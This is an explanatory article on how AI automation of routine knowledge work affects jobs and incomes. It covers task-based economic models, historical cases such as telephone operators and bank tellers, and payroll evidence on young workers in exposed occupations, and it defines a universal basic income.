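# Automating routine knowledge work and the case for and against a universal basic income

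## What routine knowledge work and a basic income are

Routine knowledge work is mental work that follows rules or patterns which people can write down or machines can learn from examples. It includes entering data, checking forms and answering standard questions from customers. Computers have been taking over parts of this work since the 1970s, and AI systems can now do much more of it. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, without a means test or a work requirement. People have argued for a UBI for reasons unrelated to automation, such as poverty and personal freedom, but the spread of AI has made it a common answer to the worry that there will be less paid work.

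### The tasks in an office job

An insurance claims clerk handles the paperwork between an accident and a payment. *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, an entry in the US government's occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists about 25 tasks for the job. The clerk checks the claim form for gaps, reads the policy to see whether it covers the damage, calculates the amount, updates the file and sends the claim on for payment or further investigation. The clerk also phones claimants to get missing details and tell them what to do next. A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. This job combines repetitive work with contact with other people. Of the people O*NET surveyed, 59 per cent called repeating the same tasks extremely important to the job, and 60 per cent reported constant contact with others.

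Economists usually classify work tasks using a scheme from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which sought to explain how computers had changed American jobs. In this scheme, a task was routine if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Computers replaced workers on a large scale in routine cognitive tasks, such as record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service like a bank teller's. They made workers more productive in nonroutine cognitive tasks, which included medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing. Among manual tasks, repetitive assembly was routine, while truck driving and cleaning were nonroutine.

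A task counted as routine if a programmer could spell out every step in advance. People do many things without being able to say how, a point Autor and his co-authors took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of their examples of a nonroutine task was reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. By the same test, adding up a claimant's covered losses is routine, but working out from a rambling letter which of two burst pipes the claimant means is nonroutine. A clerk can do this easily, but nobody can list the rules a reader uses.

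Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, have moved that line. In 2003, pattern-recognition software was marginal and could handle only rudimentary conversational speech. By 2014, when Autor published *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, computer scientists were trying to get round the problem with machines that infer, from human examples, the rules people apply without knowing them. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, judge that modern AI has arguably overcome it. If a model has learned from enough letters, no one has to write the rule for the two burst pipes.

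In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) described AI as good at tacit knowledge but untrustworthy with facts and numbers, the reverse of an ordinary program. That description is now dated, since current systems writing a letter can use ordinary software for the arithmetic and then continue writing.

So routine knowledge work now includes tasks that follow patterns as well as those that follow written rules. If "routine" came to mean "whatever AI can do", the claim that AI automates routine work would be true by definition. A sensible definition covers only tasks that recur in much the same form and for which people can say what a good result looks like. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) draws a similar boundary, counting tasks without clear criteria for success as more complex but accepting that AI can handle some tasks the 2003 scheme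 called nonroutine if the goal is clear. Writing a standard reply to a customer is therefore routine, but deciding whether to settle a lawsuit is not, even if a model can write a decent memo on the choice.

### Routine work and drudgery

Whether a machine can do a task is separate from whether people dislike doing it. Drudgery is work that the person doing it finds tedious, so two people with the same job may disagree about what counts. Data entry is usually both routine and drudgery. Proofreading is routine in the wider sense, since spelling and usage follow patterns that software can learn, but some people enjoy it and are proud of doing it well. Autor and Thompson point out that proofreading takes no special expertise by a professor's standards but is expert work for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads therefore spares the professor a chore but replaces some of the expertise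 the assistant is paid for.

Many people consider cleaning a hospital ward drudgery, and it is hard to automate. Beds, cables and patients move from day to day, so the cleaner can't follow a fixed procedure. The pay is still low. Autor explains that most able-bodied adults can do such work with little training, so workers earn no premium for doing work that is hard to automate. Extensive office automation can therefore leave this kind of drudgery unchanged.

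The hardest case is the junior lawyer who reads through thousands of emails and contracts to find the few that bear on a dispute. The reading is tedious and language models are good at it, but it also teaches the lawyer what a damaging document looks like. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) cites theoretical work by the economist Ide in which entry-level automation slows the passing of tacit knowledge from experts to novices. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* mentions a similar concern that automation will remove the work on which less experienced claims staff used to train. Autor and Thompson are less worried, and expect apprenticeships, simulators and the like to replace this on-the-job training wherever trained people are valuable enough to justify the expense. That may well happen, but someone will have to pay for training that junior staff used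 to get by doing the tedious work.

### From exposure to displacement

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The standard measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software built around it, could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. The paper estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. The measure does not distinguish tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace one.

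Those scores describe the technology of early 2023, but economists were still using them in 2026. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports new scores, with changes in both directions. AI agents, which can browse and operate other software, now directly do some tasks that once needed a purpose-built tool. But many more tasks were scored as not exposed at all, because the new method required evidence of time saved and took account of physical and in-person demands. An exposure figure is therefore hard to interpret without its date and method.

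Adoption, meaning actual use, trails well behind exposure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the 2023 exposure scores with what people were using Claude for. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94 per cent of tasks were exposed in theory, while Claude usage covered 33 per cent. The 33 per cent figure leaves out rival products, so it understates total adoption, but Anthropic attributes the delay to general causes: legal constraints, software that does not connect, and the need for a person to verify the output. Authorising a drug refill, for instance, is fully exposed in theory, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

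AI adoption can take the form of automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, or complementary use, where AI helps the worker do it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of complementary use. On Claude's website, 52 per cent of use was complementary. Anthropic calls this augmentation, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, prefer "complementary usage" because "augmenting" already has a technical meaning in the theory of economic growth.

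Displacement is a fall in the demand for workers because machines take over their tasks. It can happen without dismissals. For example, an insurer may automate clerical work and stop replacing clerks who retire. The people affected are then applicants who aren't hired and may never learn why.

Exposure and displacement can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an office has 100 claims clerks who each work 40 hours a week, and AI can halve the time for tasks that fill 30 of those hours. The other ten hours, spent on distressed callers and doubtful files, stay the same. Measured by time, the job is 75 per cent exposed. If the insurer adopts the tools fully, each clerk's old workload takes 25 hours, and the office needs 2,500 hours a week instead of 4,000. If the number of claims doesn't change, that is work for about 62 clerks. If cheaper processing helps the insurer sell more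 policies and claims rise by 60 per cent, the office needs all 100 clerks again.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that two occupations with equal average exposure can fare differently if the exposed tasks form a chain or if one task delays the rest. For example, cutting data entry to a minute does little to speed up a claim that waits three days for a missing receipt.

The clerks' history fits this picture so far. According to the archived O*NET page *Insurance Claims Clerks*, the US had 248,000 claims and policy processing clerks in 2010, and 259,000 in 2022, after twelve more years of office software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that the number of data entry keyers will fall by 25.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and the number of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators by 5.5 per cent. Such projections deserve modest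 trust, since Anthropic remarks that past ones got the direction right but improved little on extending earlier trends in a straight line.

### Market income and disposable income

A household's income depends on more than what happens to its members' jobs. Market income is income from wages, profits, interest and rent before taxes and public payments. Disposable income is what the household can spend or save after paying direct taxes and receiving public payments.

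Suppose a clerk who lives alone earns $46,900, the median pay for the job in 2023, and $100 in interest, for a market income of $47,000. If direct taxes are $8,000 (the tax and benefit amounts in this example are made up), disposable income is $39,000. If the job ends halfway through the year, market income drops to $23,550. With taxes of $3,000 and unemployment benefit of $8,000, disposable income is then $28,550. Market income has halved, while disposable income has fallen by 27 per cent. A UBI would be added to income in the same way as the unemployment benefit, but the clerk would also have received it before losing the job.

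### The five features of a basic income

Most people in the field take their definition from the Basic Income Earth Network, an educational charity known as BIEN. BIEN's *About basic income* gives five features:

- **Cash:** recipients decide what to spend it on, which rules out food parcels and vouchers.
- **Regular:** it comes at set intervals, for example every month, and not as a single grant.
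- **Individual:** each person receives it, where many benefits go to households.
- **Universal:** it goes to everyone.
- **Unconditional:** there is no means test, and nobody has to work or show willingness to work.

The list does not specify an amount. Torry (2024), in *Basic Income A Brief History of the Idea*, observes that BIEN's wording also leaves open who "all" are and how often "periodic" is. A payment of ten dollars a month to every resident would qualify. Two people who favour a UBI can therefore have in mind policies whose costs differ many times over, and much of the disagreement about what a UBI would do is really about its size.

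Many programmes that the press calls basic income lack one or more of the features.

| Programme | Cash | Regular | Individual | Universal | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical city pilot | Yes | Yes, until it ends | Usually | No | No work requirement, but often an income limit at entry |
| Alaska's dividend | Yes | Once a year | Yes | Nearly all residents | Yes, apart from residence rules |
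| Ordinary welfare benefit | Often | Yes | Often by household | No | No |

A city pilot differs from a universal basic income mainly in that it is not universal. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* calls unconditional cash for selected residents "guaranteed income", and a guaranteed income pilot is a temporary programme that provides it. The largest recent American study was not a city scheme but had the same design. It gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years (Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). Participants knew that the money would stop, and their neighbours were not getting it.

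Some pilots depart further from the definition. An explainer from the London School of Economics describes one that offered a single person up to $16,989 a year and a couple up to $24,027, minus half of anything they earned. A single person earning $20,000 would have received $6,989, and one earning $34,000 would have received nothing. Two single people who moved in together could have lost almost $10,000 a year between them. The payment was neither individual nor unconditional, so it was a form of negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as income rises.

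Alaska comes closest to a basic income, paying nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil fund regardless of what they earn. The dividend counts as a basic income only if yearly payments are regular enough, and it is far too small for those who think a basic income must cover basic needs. Ordinary welfare benefits are the furthest from a basic income because they go to people who can show that they are poor, out of work or unable to work, and they usually shrink or stop when recipients' circumstances improve.

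The question is how automating routine knowledge work affects jobs and household incomes, and whether a UBI is the right response. Heavy job losses would not be enough to justify a UBI, because help aimed at the people who lose work might do more for them at less cost. Mureithi, writing for BIEN, argues that the case for a basic income has to rest on more than managing mass unemployment, and someone who accepts that could want one even if no claims clerks lost their jobs.

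## How automating tasks can destroy or create jobs

Economists often use a task model to work out whether automation will raise or lower demand for workers. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a version in which machines take over tasks, lower costs raise demand for the work people still do, and new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

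Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. Either people or capital, meaning machines and software, can do each task. The model orders the tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, with people's advantage over machines growing towards N. Machines do the tasks below a cut-off, I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, while new tasks for people raise N.

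The total that employers pay workers, known as the wage bill, is then

W × L = Y × s

where W is the average wage, L is the number of workers, Y is value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) and s is the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers. In the simplest version of the model s equals N − I, the fraction of tasks that people do. For small changes, the percentage change in the wage bill is the percentage change in Y plus the percentage change in s.

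When software takes over a task, workers are no longer paid for it, so their share of value added falls. This is called the displacement effect. But firms adopt the software because it is cheaper, which raises value added and, with it, the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. This is called the productivity effect. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of value added and machines take over a tenth of their tasks. The workers' share drops to 54 per cent, and total wages fall unless value added rises by more than about 11 per cent.

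New tasks raise both output (Y) and labour's share of it (s). For example, software replaced some clerical work but also created work in programming, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings labour back into production.

| Effect | Demand for labour (jobs and wages together) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Falls |
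| Productivity | Rises | No change |
| Reinstatement (new tasks) | Rises | Rises |

The model does not determine how a change in the wage bill divides between jobs and wages. Weaker demand for labour reduces the number of jobs if pay holds steady, or lowers pay if people accept less to stay in work. Even where automation raises wages, they rise by less than productivity because the labour share falls.

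The productivity effect is only as large as the cost saving. If software does a task for $9 that used to cost $10 in wages, the worker loses as much as if the software did it for $1, but the saving creates far less new demand to offset the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people. Their example in 2019 was automated customer service, which they described as generally low in quality. A much better system would save more money, though it could also take over more tasks.

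An economy with many industries can also adjust by shifting work between them. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farmers bought horse-powered reapers and harvesters, the labour share in farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Total demand for labour still grew, because activity moved to industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output and was adding new kinds of jobs. The full decomposition is therefore:

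Change in wage bill = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to break down changes in the wage bill per head of population. The composition effect comes from shifts between industries, and the substitution effect comes from changes in the price of labour relative to capital. The change in task content is reinstatement (new tasks for workers) minus displacement (tasks lost to automation).

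| Per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the wage bill | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first period, new tasks almost exactly offset displacement. In the second, they offset only half of it, and productivity grew more slowly. Nobody observes displacement or reinstatement directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from changes in each industry's labour share that prices could not explain, assuming that markets were competitive. If monopoly profits reduced an industry's labour share, their method would attribute the fall to automation.

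Separate evidence suggests that new kinds of work are an important source of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. Tawil (2026) says in *The AI Labor Debate* that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. New work also tends to pay well because few people yet have the expertise for it, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* A displaced clerk may not have that expertise, and so may not benefit.

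### A hundred invoice clerks

Suppose a firm processes invoices for other companies and employs 100 clerks. A new tool halves the labour needed per invoice, so the same volume would take 50 clerks. Labour makes up 60 per cent of the firm's costs, so the cost of processing an invoice falls by 30 per cent. If the firm passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 30 per cent too.

The number of clerks it then needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 2 per cent. If the elasticity, e, is the same all the way down to the new price, then

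clerks needed = 100 × 0.5 × 0.7^(−e)

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 20 per cent and the firm needs about 60 clerks. With an elasticity of 2, sales slightly more than double and the firm needs about 102. The number of clerks stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.94, which is well above 1 because the tool cuts labour per invoice by half but the price by less than a third.

The example leaves out the cost of the tool. If the licence cost per invoice is 10 per cent of what an invoice used to cost, the price falls by only 20 per cent, and the firm with an elasticity of 2 needs 78 clerks instead of 102. If the tool is free but the firm keeps half of the saving as profit, it needs 69 clerks.

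The example also considers one firm in isolation. The first firm to cut its price may see a large rise in sales because it can take customers from its rivals, but it loses that advantage once they buy the same tool. Demand across the whole industry is probably much less elastic, since companies do not receive more invoices just because handling them has become cheaper. On the other hand, the example leaves out jobs created elsewhere when customers spend the money they save and when people are hired to build and maintain the tool. It also assumes that pay stays the same and that the clerks take on no new tasks, such as chasing disputed bills.

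Automating tasks has destroyed some jobs and created others. Tawil expects losses where demand is relatively fixed, and gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Employment can grow when demand rises enough. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century. At that rate, output must rise fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew because people bought so much more cloth once it was cheap. Hand-weavers did not share in this growth, and Tawil notes that their wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

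### Why it matters which tasks go

The invoice example accounts for the number of hours worked but not the kind of tasks done in them. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay and jobs also depends on whether machines take the simple tasks or the expert ones. Their two main premises are that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse, and that the tasks in an occupation come as a bundle, so each worker must be able to do everything the machines leave. People can therefore enter the occupation only if they can do its hardest remaining task.

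If software does an insurance claims clerk's data entry and leaves the clerk to handle the disputed claims, fewer people are qualified for the job, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. If software instead decides whether the policy covers the damage and leaves the clerk to take down details over the phone, many more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment can grow.

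Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two clerical occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks. Accounting clerks lost mostly simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, so their remaining work involved more problem-solving. The tasks inventory clerks lost included more skilled ones, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, which left them with counting and shelving.

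| US occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Two occupations could fit the theory by chance, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and scored the expertise each task required by the wording of its description, since specialised tasks tend to need uncommon words from a particular field. When an occupation came to require more expertise, its pay tended to rise and its employment to fall, relative to other occupations. The reverse happened when it came to require less. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment falling in occupations that lost more tasks than they gained.

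Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because more productive clerks ran out of work to do. They rule this out in their model by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1. Saturated demand could well explain the lost jobs, but it less easily explains the clerks' 39 per cent rise in pay. Similarly, a boom in warehousing could explain why there are more inventory clerks but not why they earn less.

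The premise that a job's tasks stay bundled together is more open to doubt. An employer may be able to split the job in two, giving the disputed claims to a few specialists and the phone calls to cheaper staff. If so, some clerks who once did the same job would gain and others would lose.

Research on office software found a pattern similar to the one among accounting clerks. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* reports that the software raised the skills that office support jobs required. Employment in those jobs fell, while the pay of college-educated women in them rose by over 3 per cent on average. Overall wages and employment in local labour markets rose modestly.

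### Operators, tellers and bookkeepers

In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network, usually converting a smaller city all at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 cities that made the change by 1940 with similar cities that had not. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after the change.

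Even so, later groups of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants for less. The productivity gains from mechanical switching were too small for cheaper phone calls to explain this. In the task model's terms, the productivity effect was weak, and reinstatement created most of the replacement jobs. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for a group of workers who had become easier to hire.

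The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to track them even if they married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators in the converted cities were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. So the employment rate can stay the same even when the people who held the jobs suffer large losses.

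Some conditions softened the loss of operators' jobs. Demand for office workers was growing strongly, and many women would have left anyway, since AT&T recorded operator turnover of up to 40 per cent a year. New demand was too weak to make up for the lost jobs in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. The change was also slow overall. Inventors had a working automatic system in the 1890s, but AT&T converted the last exchanges in its network only in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the links between switching calls and nearly everything else the company did.

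People who think fears of automation are overdone often cite bank tellers. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Bessen reports that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling financial services. Fortune (2026) describes total teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

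With Bessen's figures of 35 per cent fewer tellers per branch and 43 per cent more branches, urban banks would need about 7 per cent fewer tellers overall. The figures also don't show that cash machines caused all of the growth in branches, and anything else that led banks to expand would have protected tellers' jobs too.

Teller employment later fell. There were about 560,000 tellers in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 in 2025, about 39 per cent fewer, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. Anyone looking only at figures up to 2010 would have reached a much more reassuring conclusion about automation. Cash machines had taken over part of tellers' work but made branches cheaper to run, whereas online banking and mobile cheque deposits gave customers less reason to visit a branch. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, links the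 spike in branch closures to the spread of these services.

Spreadsheets destroyed some accounting jobs and created others. Before VisiCalc, the first modern spreadsheet program, went on sale in October 1979, changing one number on a paper spreadsheet could mean hours of recalculation by hand. *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes an article that gives figures from the American radio programme *Planet Money*: over the next 35 years, the US lost 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks and gained 600,000 for other kinds of accountant. Accounting had become cheaper and more useful, so businesses wanted more of it.

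That is a net gain of 200,000 jobs, though a growing economy would have needed more accountants even without spreadsheets. Displaced clerks also could not easily move into the new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* now lists some college education as the typical requirement for a clerk, with median pay of $50,670, and a bachelor's degree for an accountant, with median pay of $83,680. It projects that the number of clerks will fall by another 6 per cent between 2025 and 2035, largely because of software.

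### When machines can do nearly every task

In all of these cases people could move to work that machines could not do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models what happens as that work runs out. In the model, output requires both physical capital, such as buildings, robots and computer hardware, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. The result depends on whether AI complements people or substitutes for them.

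AI and human labour are complements if some essential tasks always need a person. As AI becomes cheap and plentiful, those tasks limit how much can be produced, and people can charge more for doing them. Labour then keeps a substantial share of income even if AI does a vast amount of work, and wages rise with output. Autor and Thompson's argument implies, however, that competition will hold down pay in an individual occupation if its last human task is one anybody can do, such as pressing an approval button.

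AI and people become substitutes once AI can do every essential task. Human work still adds to output in this case, for which Growiec and colleagues cite the economists Korinek and Suh, but production no longer depends on it. The price of using AI then caps the wage. If an AI system handles a claim for $2, an insurer has no reason to pay a clerk more than that for the same result, so a clerk who handles ten claims an hour can earn at most $20 an hour. If the AI price falls to two cents a claim, that maximum falls to 20 cents.

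Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share to fall steeply in this world, but wages can still rise if output grows enough. Suppose output grows tenfold and the number of workers stays the same. If the labour share drops from 60 to 10 per cent, average pay rises by two-thirds. If it drops to 1 per cent, average pay falls by 83 per cent.

Whether wages rise or collapse near full automation depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is whether there will always be more valuable tasks that machines can't do, or that customers insist on having a person do. The second is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. While computer hardware is scarce, AI services stay expensive and the ceiling on wages stays high. A shortage of robots could even help manual workers for a time while hurting office workers. The third is whether new tasks go to people at all. New tasks such as typing letters protected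 later groups of young women from the loss of switchboard jobs because only people could do them. If AI can do a new task from the day it appears, creating that task does not help workers.

Economists disagree about how likely this is. Tawil quotes Korinek's view that labour could become "optional for the economy" if developers build AI with general human abilities, and contrasts it with the view that AI will raise demand for work centred on people. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to stop being most people's main source of income, but they do not predict mass unemployment, since some people might keep working for very low pay.

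## What has happened to employment in exposed jobs

By late 2026 AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States, but the number of young people working in the most exposed occupations had fallen. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. Interest rates rose in 2022, as the hiring boom of the COVID-19 pandemic was ending and firms were getting used to remote work. Any of these changes could have hurt young office workers at about the same time.

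### The American job market

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Economists found the figures hard to reconcile with other indicators (Global News, *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

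One month's total is weak evidence of AI's effect on employment. The Labor Department had just lowered its counts for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, so a later revision could easily turn a loss of 6,000 into a gain.

Rates of hiring and firing are more useful. Irwin (2026) reports in *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* that employers laid off or discharged 1 per cent of workers in October, close to a historic low, and hired at a rate of 3.4 per cent. If AI were displacing large numbers of existing employees, layoffs should be rising. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" market, which is good for people who have jobs but hard on those looking for one.

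The unemployment rate for recent graduates has passed 5 per cent and is now higher than that of the whole workforce for the first time in over three decades, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*. About 40 per cent of recent graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, but that share has been similar for decades, so chatbots can't be the main reason for it.

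### Payroll records by age and exposure

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data from the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure scores, divided them into five groups and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

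The paper found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent up to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Earlier research by Yale's Budget Lab, which the paper cites, also found no widespread fall in exposed jobs. The results are different when the workers are split by age.

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
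|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total. More than half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, which is why growth in the other groups did not fully make up for the losses.

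Customer service involves a lot of routine knowledge work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates its figures monthly, reports that employment has fallen noticeably among customer service representatives up to age 30 and grown among older ones. The pattern is similar for software developers. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

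Young women have fared worse than young men. In the most exposed occupations, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.5 per cent for men. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly in the least exposed occupations, so the Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to more women working in exposed jobs.

Employers have reduced their young staff by hiring less. Since 2022 the hiring rate has fallen further for young people in exposed occupations than for those in other work. Young workers have also become less likely to resign or be dismissed, and this drop has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms were replacing their junior employees with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have stayed level or risen.

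How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to estimate how much of the Claude use in each occupation was automation and how much was complementary. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) by which their occupation scored higher on automation. The effect faded with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with gains of one or two percentage points for workers over 40.

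This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates would particularly affect the occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But it relies on data from users of one company's product, and workers in some of the occupations that score lowest on complementary use hardly use Claude.

Base pay has changed little. It has grown somewhat more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer in exposed jobs, though not especially for the young, and starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious link with exposure. The ADP figures leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations. Pay may also be slow to adjust. Or, based on Autor and Thompson's theory, AI may have removed simple tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, so that the effects on pay have cancelled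 out.

### How the 19 per cent is calculated

The paper's best-known result is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The calculation needs only two numbers from the table. Suppose there were 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022. An 11 per cent fall leaves 890. If their number had grown by 10 per cent, as it did in less exposed jobs, there would be 1,100. The shortfall is

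1 − 890 / 1,100 = 19 per cent

Of the 210 missing workers in this example, 110 are an actual decline and 100 are growth that did not happen, so the 19 per cent does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs lost their jobs. The measure also depends on the comparison group. A young person who became a home health aide instead of a junior programmer would count twice, once as a loss in exposed work and once as growth in less exposed work.

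The first version of the paper, in August 2025, became known for a figure of 13 per cent. This came from a regression comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a firm cutting all its jobs at the same rate would not affect the result. The regression figure later rose to 16 per cent. By the simple method, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). Comparing 13 per cent with 19 per cent therefore mixes two measures.

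The regression results have weakened since then, mainly because the researchers improved how they match ADP's job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. Under the first release's sample rules, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5 per cent, less than half its former size, and could be due to chance. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth has held steady at about 12 per cent. Under looser rules that keep more firms in the sample, the estimated falls are about 7 and 11 per cent respectively, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

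The regression is the better guide to cause because the simple gap includes anything that hit the kinds of firms where young people do exposed work, such as a bad year for advertising agencies. Removing those shocks shrinks the gap and changes its timing. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the within-firm decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The researchers accept that earlier falls were probably due at least partly to something other than AI.

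### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding by making borrowing more expensive, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring entry-level workers first. If exposed occupations were especially sensitive to interest rates, the rate increases alone could have produced the gap.

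Jobs exposed to AI appear to be less sensitive to interest rates than average. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest rates barely changes that figure. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from old ones, so it may miss some of the effect of rising rates on junior office staff in 2022.

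A general hiring slump could also look like an AI effect. Rodgers and Kassens at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis argue that young people suffer most when hiring is slow everywhere. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. A slump would therefore reduce the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in these jobs more than in jobs that people start at 18. In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to similar gaps in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

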